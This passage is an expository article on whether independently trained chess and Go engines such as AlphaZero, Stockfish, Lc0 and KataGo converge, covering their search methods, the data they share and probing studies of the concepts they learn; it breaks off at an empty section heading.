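# Do independently trained superhuman game engines converge on the same concepts and flaws?

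## How do these engines work, and how independent are they?

A chess or Go engine is a program that takes a position on the board and returns a move. Chess engines overtook the best humans in the 1990s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Go engines took longer because each turn offers many more moves. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Free programs now play both games at a superhuman level, meaning that they beat the best humans in normal play.

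Several groups built these programs, some with different methods and others by repeating one method from scratch. Researchers can therefore test whether superhuman engines converge, meaning that they end up alike without copying from one another. Engines can be alike in their internal representation of a position, the moves they choose, their ordinary errors, or a flaw that an opponent can deliberately exploit. Evidence of one kind of similarity is not automatically evidence of the others. Any such similarity is weak evidence of convergence if one engine got its judgement from the other, which is common.

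### From a position to a move

Most strong engines have two parts, an evaluation and a search. The evaluation assigns a number to a single position. The search explores possible continuations and applies the evaluation where it stops, since no program can follow every line to the end in either game. On an empty Go board, a player has 362 options, counting a pass, and a game typically lasts hundreds of moves.

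A small invented tree shows how the two common types of search differ. The engine can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. Evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss for the engine) to +1 (a certain win).

| Engine's move | Opponent's reply | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | +0.3 |
| A | a2 | +0.5 |
| B | b1 | −0.4 |
| B | b2 | +0.9 |

Alpha-beta search, the method used by Deep Blue and the chess engine Stockfish, assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the engine. Suppose the engine is choosing between moves A and B, and the worst reply to A leaves it with a score of +0.3. The search then turns to B and finds that one reply, b1, scores −0.4. B is therefore worth at most −0.4, so the engine can choose A without examining the other reply, b2.

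If the search had examined b2 first, it would have had to examine both replies, so programs of this type put a lot of effort into examining the strongest replies early. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the search used by Stockfish 8, a version from 2016. It used shallow searches to order the moves for deeper ones, and it followed captures and checks through to a quiet position before applying its evaluation. It also dropped some branches on rules of thumb, without proof that they were irrelevant.

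The same paper introduced AlphaZero, DeepMind's engine for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, which uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Here a neural network supplies two outputs for each position. The policy output is a probability for every legal move, and the value output is an estimate of the game's result. The search adds one position at a time to its tree. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it has not examined before. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the scoring rule for the Go engine KataGo, which is close to AlphaZero's:

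score(m) = V(m) + c · P(m) · √N / (1 + N(m))

V(m) is the average value of the positions examined so far beneath move m, P(m) is the policy's probability for m, N(m) is the number of visits to m, N is the total number of visits to all the moves at that point, and c is a constant. The first term is larger for moves with better results so far, and the second is larger for moves that have a high policy probability but few visits. Each new value updates the averages of the moves that led to it. When the search reaches its visit limit, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

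Suppose that in the invented tree the policy gives A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.7, and the value output is +0.3 after A and +0.4 after B. Suppose also that each move has had one visit and that c is 1. A then scores 0.51 and B scores 0.89, so the search explores B. If the policy rates b1 as the opponent's most likely reply, the search evaluates b1 next, and B's average drops from 0.4 to 0. The scores become 0.56 for A and 0.40 for B, so the search explores A and evaluates a1 at +0.3. The scores are then 0.50 and 0.47, so the search explores A again. A gets more visits than B as the search continues, and the engine plays A, as the alpha-beta engine did.

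The two searches still value B differently. Alpha-beta puts it at −0.4, the worst case, while MCTS at this stage puts it at 0, an average. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks, whose errors tend to cancel over many positions, whereas alpha-beta carries the largest error up to the top of the tree. A single wrong evaluation at b1 would be enough to make alpha-beta reject B. But if the policy had given b1 a tiny probability, MCTS might have gone a long time without examining it, and B would have kept its good average even though b1 refutes it. Engines with identical evaluations can therefore choose different moves, and a shared choice of move doesn't mean that their evaluations match.

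The methods also differ in speed. In 2017 AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. The Stockfish team reports over 500 million per second for version 18 on the best hardware.

### The AlphaZero recipe and the engines that follow it

AlphaZero's training starts from a network with random parameters. The program plays both sides of a game, running 800 simulations of MCTS for each move. For every position it stores π, the share of visits that each move received, and at the end of the game it adds the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

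loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value output v towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy output p towards the distribution produced by the search, and the third, weighted by a constant λ, keeps the parameters from growing large. The search usually improves on the raw policy, so training on its output makes the network somewhat stronger, and the improved network then plays the next games. Training uses no human games. The chess run took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips and produced 44 million games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest.

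DeepMind did not release its code or networks, so others rebuilt the system from the published description. Volunteers used their own computers to train Leela Zero, a Go engine that its developers call "a fairly faithful reimplementation" of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues at Facebook (2019) tried to copy AlphaZero as closely as the papers allowed, but had to guess a few settings DeepMind had not stated. An early version of their engine won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

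KataGo keeps the self-play loop, but its network also learns to predict the final score, the owner of each point on the board and the opponent's next move, and it receives some Go-specific inputs. Wu estimates that these and other changes cut the computation needed to surpass ELF OpenGo by a factor of about 50. KataGo still started from random play. It then trained for years, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) calls it the strongest Go engine publicly available at the time.

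Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) applies the same recipe to chess, though its networks have changed more than the recipe has. Early networks were convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring squares. BT4, the network that *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines, is a 15-layer transformer, in which a single layer can combine information from any of the 64 squares.

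Elo ratings measure playing strength. They are computed from game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their score, and a 400-point lead corresponds to roughly ten wins for every loss. Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players that produced them, so a rating from games against humans cannot be compared with one from an engine tournament. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) quotes ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Lc0 from one long-running engine list, dated April 19, 2026.

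That gap would predict a score of about 77% for Stockfish, but it scored 57.5% against Lc0 in the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, according to the results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Hardware and starting positions probably account for much of the difference. In the 2026 final, Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 to 41. All three engines play far above the human range. The Stockfish team estimated that even version 11, the last without a neural network, would match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time.

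### Ways in which engines depend on each other

Any two engines for the same game will show some agreement because they share its rules. If a position has only one winning move, two strong engines will both play it, however they were developed. This is one reason to be careful when interpreting the move-match rate, the share of positions in which two engines choose the same move.

Engines can share a training method without sharing data or weights. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo each learned from their own self-play games, but both were trained to predict the game's result and the moves the search would prefer. Situations that rarely come up in self-play would be rare in both sets of games, so both networks could end up weak in them.

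The type of network matters for similar reasons. According to the project website *Adversarial policies in Go*, one attack worked against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several commercial Go engines, all of which used convolutional networks at the time. Convolution is known to carry information across the board only a few points per layer, so Wu gave KataGo extra layers that pool information from the whole board. A limitation that comes with the type of network would show up in separate training runs even if the training recipe didn't cause it.

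Shared code is usually easy to spot in open-source projects, though names can mislead. In 2021 ChessBase began selling Fat Fritz 2, an engine that the Stockfish developers described as a copy of a recent development version of Stockfish with minor modifications. Counting it as an independent engine would in effect count Stockfish twice. Lc0 has a weaker tie to Stockfish. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page, Stockfish co-author Gary Linscott started Lc0 as a chess adaptation of Leela Zero. Leela Zero's documentation lists the early version of Lc0 as Stockfish ported to the Leela Zero framework.

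Projects that share no code can still share training data. Two networks that learn from the same games may evaluate positions differently, because their size, type and training targets differ. A network is much less independent of another engine if it is trained to imitate that engine's evaluations, because training then directly penalises disagreement. Agreement between the two mainly shows that the training worked, so their remaining disagreements are more informative.

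The cleanest test of what a recipe produces is therefore to run it twice from scratch. The KataGo project's own history lists three major runs of this kind, g65, g104 and g170, between February 2019 and June 2020. g170 used no outside data for its first 117 days, but the developers experimented with limited amounts in its last 40. The current public run, kata1, is not a fourth independent run, because it continued from where g170 stopped.

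### How Stockfish came to learn from Lc0

Stockfish is the main case because its relation to the AlphaZero family has changed between versions. The version that AlphaZero played in 2017 evaluated positions with a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and possession of both bishops. Developers wrote the features by hand and set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The evaluation contained no neural network, and nothing in it came from self-play with MCTS.

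In August 2020 Stockfish added NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", an idea that came from computer shogi. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that a chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program recomputes only the parts those inputs affect. This makes the network fast enough for alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor. Its inputs are basic facts about the position instead of a list of chess concepts. In tests, NNUE gained about 90 Elo over the handcrafted evaluation. Stockfish 12 made it the default later that year and kept the old evaluation as an option.

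The first NNUE networks learned from millions of positions that a moderate-depth search had evaluated. At that stage Stockfish was still largely independent of the AlphaZero family. This changed in June 2021, when Stockfish began using a network trained on data that Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) publishes under an open licence, according to Lc0's *The importance of open data* (2021). Stockfish 14, released the next month, combined billions of positions evaluated by Lc0 with billions evaluated by Stockfish.

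Lc0's contribution to Stockfish then grew. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, removed the handcrafted evaluation entirely. When the Stockfish team announced version 17, it called Lc0's open data "essential" for training its networks. The training process for version 18, released in early 2026, could draw on over 100 billion positions of Lc0 evaluation data.

NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates the release of Stockfish 19 to September 5. The Stockfish developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Lc0 network. In version 14, Lc0 had been only one of two sources of scores. The developers also removed a second, smaller network that had handled lopsided positions since version 16.1. Version 19 gained up to 44 Elo over version 18.

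Stockfish still differs from Lc0 in several ways. It uses alpha-beta search, examines far more positions, and has a small network with a different design. Its programmers also still choose some of the network's inputs. Version 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and version 19 dropped the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. A researcher who found a representation of threats inside Stockfish 18 would have to account for the one its programmers had put there.

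Stockfish has lost most of its independence from Lc0 in judging positions. When Stockfish 8 and AlphaZero agreed about a position in 2017, they had reached the same evaluation separately, one using human-designed features and the other a self-taught network. Agreement between Stockfish 19 and Lc0 is close to what Stockfish's training aimed to produce. As far as the two projects' announcements show, training data has gone only from Lc0 to Stockfish. Any comparison of the two engines needs to state the versions used, because older results can't be assumed to hold for current releases.

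The link extends to a third engine, which was trained on Stockfish's evaluations. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess transformer built at DeepMind that plays without search. To create its training data, Stockfish 16 evaluated every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess, at 50 milliseconds per move, which gave about 15 billion examples. The largest model, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these evaluations and plays the move with the highest prediction. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

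Ruoss and colleagues describe Stockfish's network as trained on the estimates of an earlier Stockfish that used human heuristics. The project's release notes contradict this for version 14 and later, whose networks were trained with data from Lc0. Because the transformer was trained on Stockfish 16's evaluations, it very likely learned some of Lc0's way of evaluating positions indirectly.

### Mixing among the Go engines

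The Go engines have also mixed, though this is less well documented. Around the beginning of May 2018, the Leela Zero project started using the ELF network's weights inside its own program, and the resulting hybrid beat Leela Zero's best network by 402 games to 29. 361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns* tracks how Leela Zero's openings shifted over the following weeks away from an early corner invasion that had dominated its play. The author did not know whether Leela Zero had trained on the hybrid's games and leaves open whether ELF caused the shift. It is safest to treat the two engines as independent before May 2018 and as possibly linked afterwards.

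KataGo's networks have also changed. In April 2026 its public run began generating games with a network that outside contributors had trained, partly on additional data of their own. In late August, when it had produced over 106 million games, the run started switching to transformers. KataGo's training site now lists a transformer as its strongest network. Results about KataGo from before that summer concern convolutional networks.

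The table rates the main pairs on each kind of dependence.

| Pair | Rules | Recipe | Network type | Code | Training data | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 and AlphaZero | Same | Different | Stockfish 8 had none | Separate | Separate | None |
| Stockfish 19 and Lc0 | Same | Different | Different | Early ties | Heavily shared | Stockfish learns from Lc0's scores |
| AlphaZero and Lc0 | Same | Same | Same at first; Lc0 later moved to transformers | Separate | Separate | None |
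| DeepMind's searchless transformer and Stockfish 16 | Same | Different | Different | Separate | Stockfish supplied the evaluations | Transformer learns from Stockfish's scores |
| Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo | Same | Same | Same | Separate, but ELF's network ran inside Leela Zero | Unclear after May 2018 | None known |
| KataGo (g104) and ELF OpenGo | Nearly the same; KataGo varied them in training | Same, with additions | Same | Separate | Separate | None |
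| KataGo g104 and g170 | Nearly the same; g170 added Japanese rules | Same, with improvements | Same | Same | Separate for at least 117 days | None known |

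## Do human concepts appear inside the engines?

Chess players describe positions with concepts such as king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop. AlphaZero was not given these concepts and learned only from the rules and the results of its own games. If its network and networks trained by other methods all compute them anyway, the game itself probably leads strong players to these concepts. To check whether a network computes a concept, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given position.

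### How a probe looks for a concept

The standard tool is the linear probe. A researcher chooses a concept whose value a program can calculate for any position, runs many positions through the network and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then fits a formula that predicts the concept from those activations:

ĉ = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight per activation, b is a constant and ĉ is the predicted value. The fitting adjusts w and b while the network stays fixed. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a king is in check, a further function turns the sum into a probability.

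The next step is to score the probe on positions that played no part in the fitting. For numerical concepts the usual score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value for a position and c̄ is the average over all the test positions. Suppose that four positions have true values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that the probe predicts 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the average add up to 5, so r² is 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

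A high score alone doesn't show that the network has learned the concept, because the concept is a function of the board and the network's input already contains all the information needed to calculate it. Later layers can't add information, but they can put it into a form that a weighted sum can read. Researchers therefore often fit a second probe to the raw input or to an untrained network and compare the scores. Even a large difference is only a correlation. The network may be computing something else that usually accompanies the concept, or it may compute the concept without using it to choose a move. A low score doesn't show that the concept is absent, because the network may encode it in a way that no weighted sum can recover.

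### AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, set the pattern for later work on game engines. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2022, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was one of its authors. The team took positions from 100,000 human games and typically fitted each probe on 100,000 positions. AlphaZero's network had 20 layers with 16,384 activations each, which gives a probe plenty of room to fit accidents in the data. The fitting therefore minimised the average squared error plus a penalty:

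(1/N) Σ (w · zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

N is the number of positions, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe relies on a small share of the activations. The team repeated this for every concept and layer, and for networks saved at many points over a million training steps. This let them map which concepts appear, where in the network, and when in training.

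Many of the concepts were terms from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation, such as king safety and threats. The team programmed another 116 concepts, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

Probes recovered many human concepts well. Early in training they could barely predict Stockfish 8's total score, but by 64,000 steps they predicted it with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Many other concepts became readable at around 32,000 steps, shortly after the network began to favor standard opening moves. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer, which suggests that the network computes such threats in stages.

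In well-trained networks, some concepts, including threats and material imbalance (a bonus or penalty for particular combinations of pieces), were easiest to read in an early layer and then became much harder to read. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers had either used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe misses. The probes did badly throughout on a few concepts, most of which involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The method may be partly responsible, since pawns are spread over many squares and the probes are penalised for using many activations.

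The team also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe's score was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish 8's evaluation did not need to account for this, because its search follows captures through before evaluating. AlphaZero's search does not, so its network has to recognise when an exchange is only half complete. The type of search an engine uses therefore affects which concepts its evaluation needs, which is a reason for engines with different searches to differ.

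McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's value output from human concepts. When they used only the differences in the number of each type of piece, the fitted piece values settled close to the conventional values beginners learn. When they used broader concepts, material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. Before seeing these results, Kramnik compared networks from successive stages of training, using only their games. He found a similar order, in which the first big improvement was in judging material and the next ones concerned king safety.

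The most useful evidence on convergence comes from a second training run, in which the same concepts became readable at similar layers and at similar points in training. The concepts were therefore not a fluke of one run. The result is weaker evidence about engines in general, because both runs used the same training method and network design.

The labels also limit what the study can show. People designed Stockfish 8's evaluation, so the probes could detect only quantities that chess programmers thought worth calculating, not concepts that nobody had thought of. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later study of a chess network, uses the same terms and argues that Stockfish 8's playing strength is irrelevant because they serve only as readable descriptions of a position. That is reasonable, but a low r² for threats could still mean either that the network doesn't represent threats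 or that it weighs them differently from Stockfish's programmers.

### Stockfish's own network

Stockfish allows a more direct comparison because several versions contained both the handcrafted evaluation and a neural network (NNUE). *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson's 2024 doctoral dissertation, includes a 2023 study with Yngvi Björnsson that compared the two in Stockfish 14.1. They calculated the 13 main handcrafted terms for 100,000 positions and fitted a weighted sum of them to each evaluation. The fit to the handcrafted evaluation was almost perfect (r² = 0.999), as expected, because that evaluation is itself a sum of these terms. Combined in this simple way, the human terms explained just under half of the variation in the network's evaluations (r² = 0.497).

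This figure and AlphaZero's, which seems to be 0.75, come from different tests, so they don't show that Stockfish's network is less human-like. The AlphaZero probe could use thousands of activations to predict one human score, whereas here 13 human terms had to predict the network's output. The second task is harder. Even if a network contained all 13 terms, they could predict its output poorly because it combined them in a more complicated way or added others.

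Pálsson and Björnsson also ran ordinary probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. Every concept they tested was easier to read from the hidden layer than from the input. Material was easy to read in all phases of the game. Probes for "winnable", a term that lowers the score in endgames known to be hard to win, improved more than fourfold. King safety and threats remained hard to read.

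The result for king safety shows the trouble with human labels. King safety's estimated contribution to the network's evaluation was less than a quarter of its contribution to the handcrafted one. But in positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who was better, the network usually judged attacks more accurately. The handcrafted evaluation tended to overestimate the danger when a queen or rook could give check. Even without any search, the network also detected forks and pawns about to promote. The network clearly responds to danger to the king, but in a way that the programmers' formula for king safety does not capture.

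The first versions of Stockfish's network learned from scores based on the handcrafted evaluation, as *Chess AI* (2021) notes, so their training data already reflected human concepts. Later versions learned partly from Lc0. Human concepts in Stockfish's network are therefore much weaker evidence of independent discovery than the same concepts in AlphaZero, which learned from neither a handcrafted evaluation nor another engine.

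### Hex and Go

If the pattern comes from learning a game through self-play, it should show up in other games. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges of the board. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style program for a 9×9 board. They looked for nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner can fill the other to connect the pieces.

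Their control was stricter than a probe of the raw input. They randomly rearranged the board's cells, in the same way for every position, which preserved the information but made the shapes meaningless. They then subtracted the accuracy of a probe fitted to these scrambled boards. Even after this subtraction, the program's network encoded most of the patterns well.

Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the program could use each pattern, by building positions in which it would win only if it answered an intrusion correctly. By the end of training it could use all the patterns that help a player connect. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whichever player fills them. The fully trained program still wasted moves on these cells in about a quarter of the tests, and its network encoded them less clearly. They point out that a wasted move does no harm if the program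 wins anyway. Self-play rewards only the result, so it does little to teach a network concepts that only make play more efficient, even if people find them useful.

The program's play improved on these tests before the probes did. This fits how AlphaZero trains: the search finds good moves first, and the network then learns to predict them. Patterns that could win the game immediately were easiest to read in the final layers, and patterns that would matter only later in the middle ones. Smaller networks of two and four layers had the same arrangement. Lovering and colleagues saw a similar tendency in the AlphaZero chess results, where material imbalance was clearest in earlier layers and check in later ones, though this was an informal reading of someone else's plots.

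In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected about 10,000 Go games that volunteers had annotated move by move. They fitted probes to two networks to predict whether the comment on a position would contain a given Go term. One network, ELF OpenGo, learned from self-play. The other learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and reached only a good amateur level.

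Each probe's score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random position whose comment does not. Guessing would score 0.5. "Pincer", an attack on a stone that has approached a corner, scored 0.91 in both networks. "Atari", a threat to capture on the next move, scored 0.69 in the imitation network and 0.73 in ELF OpenGo. "Ko", a repeating capture, had one of the larger gaps, at 0.80 and 0.86. Across all the words, the two networks' scores correlated at 0.97.

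The agreement between networks with different designs and training is striking, but it's weak evidence that superhuman engines converge. An amateur-level network scored almost as well as a superhuman one, so what the probes measured has little to do with superhuman strength. Much of the correlation probably comes from the words themselves. Pincers happen in recognisable corner positions, so almost any network that processes the board sensibly would make them easy to predict, while a word like "up" has so many uses that no network could help much. The study does show that these networks' activations carry more information about Go terms than about ordinary words, and that an untrained network does worse.

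### Do human concepts fade as a network works?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) give a more pessimistic account in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They probed DeepMind's 270-million-parameter chess transformer, which learned from Stockfish 16's evaluations and plays without search. Their standard positions came from a test suite of 1,500 positions sorted by strategic theme. They looked for six of these themes, including control of the centre, open lines and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight).

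The best linear method identified these concepts with 77% to 86% accuracy on standard positions. Accuracy was highest in the early layers, at around 80% to 85%, and had typically dropped to 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. The paper concludes that the network's representations shift from human-like to "alien" as it works towards a move.

They then tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that memorised openings are useless. Players rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. When the researchers fitted a probe to standard positions and tested it on these, accuracy fell:

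| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advance of the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advance of the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding. They describe it as 10–20%, but it ranges from about 1 to 12 percentage points across their three types of probe.

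Neither conclusion follows from the data alone. A probe fitted to one kind of position often does worse on another, even if the network handles both equally well, because the probe can pick up details that happened to accompany the concept in the first set. Fitting the probe to Chess960 positions avoids this, but 240 positions are very few for a network with 1,024 numbers per token. When the researchers tried it, accuracy on Chess960 rose in nine of the 18 combinations of concept and probe and fell in the other nine. Too little data could also explain why the study's most flexible probe, a small neural network, did worse than the linear ones in every test.

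The decline in later layers is better established, since AlphaZero showed it for some concepts too. But a concept that becomes harder to read may still be there. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, showed this with a network that compressed a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuilt it almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe of the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen. The rebuilt board still showed the queen clearly, so the 32 numbers must have contained that information in a form the linear probe couldn't read. The chess transformer's last layers also only have to predict how good one move is, so they may no longer need a separate record of the concepts behind it.

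### From encoding a concept to using it

Even if a probe can detect a concept perfectly, the engine may not use that concept to choose its move. We could test this by changing the concept and seeing whether the move changes, but this is difficult on a chessboard because one change often causes others. For example, moving a queen that is pinned to its king off the line would remove the pin but also expose the king to check.

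Pálsson and Björnsson avoided this problem by training versions of Stockfish 15.1's network from scratch, each time discarding every position that contained a particular concept, such as only one side having both bishops. Each version then played 9,000 games against a network trained on the full data. If the version trained without a concept lost more often, the concept had been useful.

| Concept missing from training | Loss in strength (Elo) |
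|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was deliberately useless, and its loss was too small to distinguish from chance. In the normal network, probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair about equally well, although the bishop pair was worth twice as much. Across all six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the concept's value in Elo was 0.69, which could easily be chance with so few concepts.

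The drop in a probe's accuracy when the concept was missing from training was a better guide. Accuracy fell noticeably for the important concepts and hardly changed for the others. With a neural-network probe, the drop had a correlation of 0.92 with Elo value. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that discarding positions with a concept may also remove other useful lessons those positions contain.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, November 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of the gap. It studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the move a human of a given rating would play. Maia-2 is not a superhuman engine, but unlike other chess networks, it lets a researcher switch between novice and strong play without changing the position or the network's parameters.

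The researchers collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest skill setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They then probed the network for 172 concepts, including threats to particular pieces, king safety and control of squares. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly varied between settings, which suggests that the blunders at the lowest setting don't come from a failure to represent threats. A probe fitted at one setting also worked well at the others.

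Next, the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns the activations into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest setting, the share of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the final layer only on activations from the highest setting, the share at the lowest setting still reached 80.0%. The activations already contained the information needed to choose the better move, but the original final layer did not use it.

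A layer trained for one concept did poorly on positions that depended on another, so the new layers were apparently not just better at chess in general. Jiao and colleagues also strengthened the activations associated with a concept, without retraining. This raised the best-move rate at the lowest setting to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random activations, so the concept's activations influence the move.

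If probes can read nearly the same concepts from a network whether it plays like a novice or an expert, then two engines with the same probe scores could also play very differently. The study does not show how often this happens in superhuman engines, whose training to win gives no incentive to ignore a detected threat. It also tested only concepts visible on the current board, not long-term plans.

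### Concepts that humans lack

All these studies start from a list of human concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead started from an engine, AlphaZero, and looked for concepts that people don't have.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge. To count as knowledge, it has to help with a task, and to count as a unit, it has to leave out whatever is irrelevant. They represent each concept as a vector v, a direction in the activations z of one layer. For a concept visible in a single position, v · z has to be higher in positions with the concept than in those without it. For a plan, v · z has to be higher along the line selected by AlphaZero's search than along a weaker alternative. Many vectors satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one with the smallest ‖v‖₁, which keeps most of its entries at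 or near zero. Finding this vector is a convex optimisation problem, a type that computers can solve reliably, and it needs little data.

Most vectors found this way would represent familiar or useless ideas, so the researchers apply two filters. The first is teachability. They train another AI agent that lacks the concept on examples of it, and check whether this helps the agent with the relevant task. The second is novelty. They compare the activations that AlphaZero's network produces for its own games with those it produces for human games, and keep only the vectors with information that the human games lack. The human games contained a wider variety of board positions, so a lack of variety in them doesn't explain the difference. Because this test covers only recorded games, it can't rule out that some player knows an idea that rarely comes up in them.

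One example that passed the filters comes from a position with attacking chances on the kingside. Most players would capture on h5 with the rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. Every element of the plan is familiar. Schut and colleagues say the concepts they found are often like this, combining known ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. They suggest that AlphaZero lacks human players' fixed expectations about which ideas belong in which positions.

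To test whether people could learn the concepts, the researchers recruited four top grandmasters. All four were current or former world champions, according to the journal version, *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to examples, and were then tested again. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions than before.

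The journal version calls this a preliminary study, and four people is a small sample, even if they are among the best players in history. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the players' scores could rise either because they learned the particular concept or because they got better at guessing what kind of move AlphaZero plays. A before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the two. The result is good evidence that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's choices, but weaker evidence that each vector corresponds to one distinct idea.

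No published study appears to have checked whether a second engine has the same new concepts. The teachability filter does use another AI agent, but the researchers trained that agent on the concept, so its success shows that a network can learn the concept from AlphaZero, not whether it would develop the concept independently. A simple first check would be to give Lc0 the grandmasters' test positions and see whether it picks AlphaZero's moves, though it could pick them without using the same concepts. Researchers also can't look for AlphaZero's vectors directly in Lc0, because a direction in one network's activations has no fixed meaning in another's. They would need a method for matching the two networks' activations.

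## Do separately trained networks represent positions in the same way?

Probes can find the same concept in two networks that store it differently. For example, one network might have only two activations, the material balance m and a king-safety score s, while a second network has the activations m + s and m − s. A linear probe can read both concepts perfectly from either network, because the second network's activations add up to 2m and their difference is 2s. But no activation in one network matches an activation in the other, and the direction that represents king safety in the first represents m − s in the second.

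One example comes from networks that learn Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs. Researchers usually train these networks on lists of moves, without showing them the board. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty did badly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) made the probes work by relabelling squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player to move. A network that used black and white would contain the same information, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two sets of labels.

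A network like OthelloGPT seems to keep only one record of the board that a linear probe can read. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a probe read the squares with 99.4% accuracy, but after the directions it relied on were removed, a new probe did no better than guessing. This makes networks easier to compare, since two probes can't be picking up different copies of the same board. But anyone comparing them still has to specify which differences in organisation to ignore.

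### Comparing activations directly

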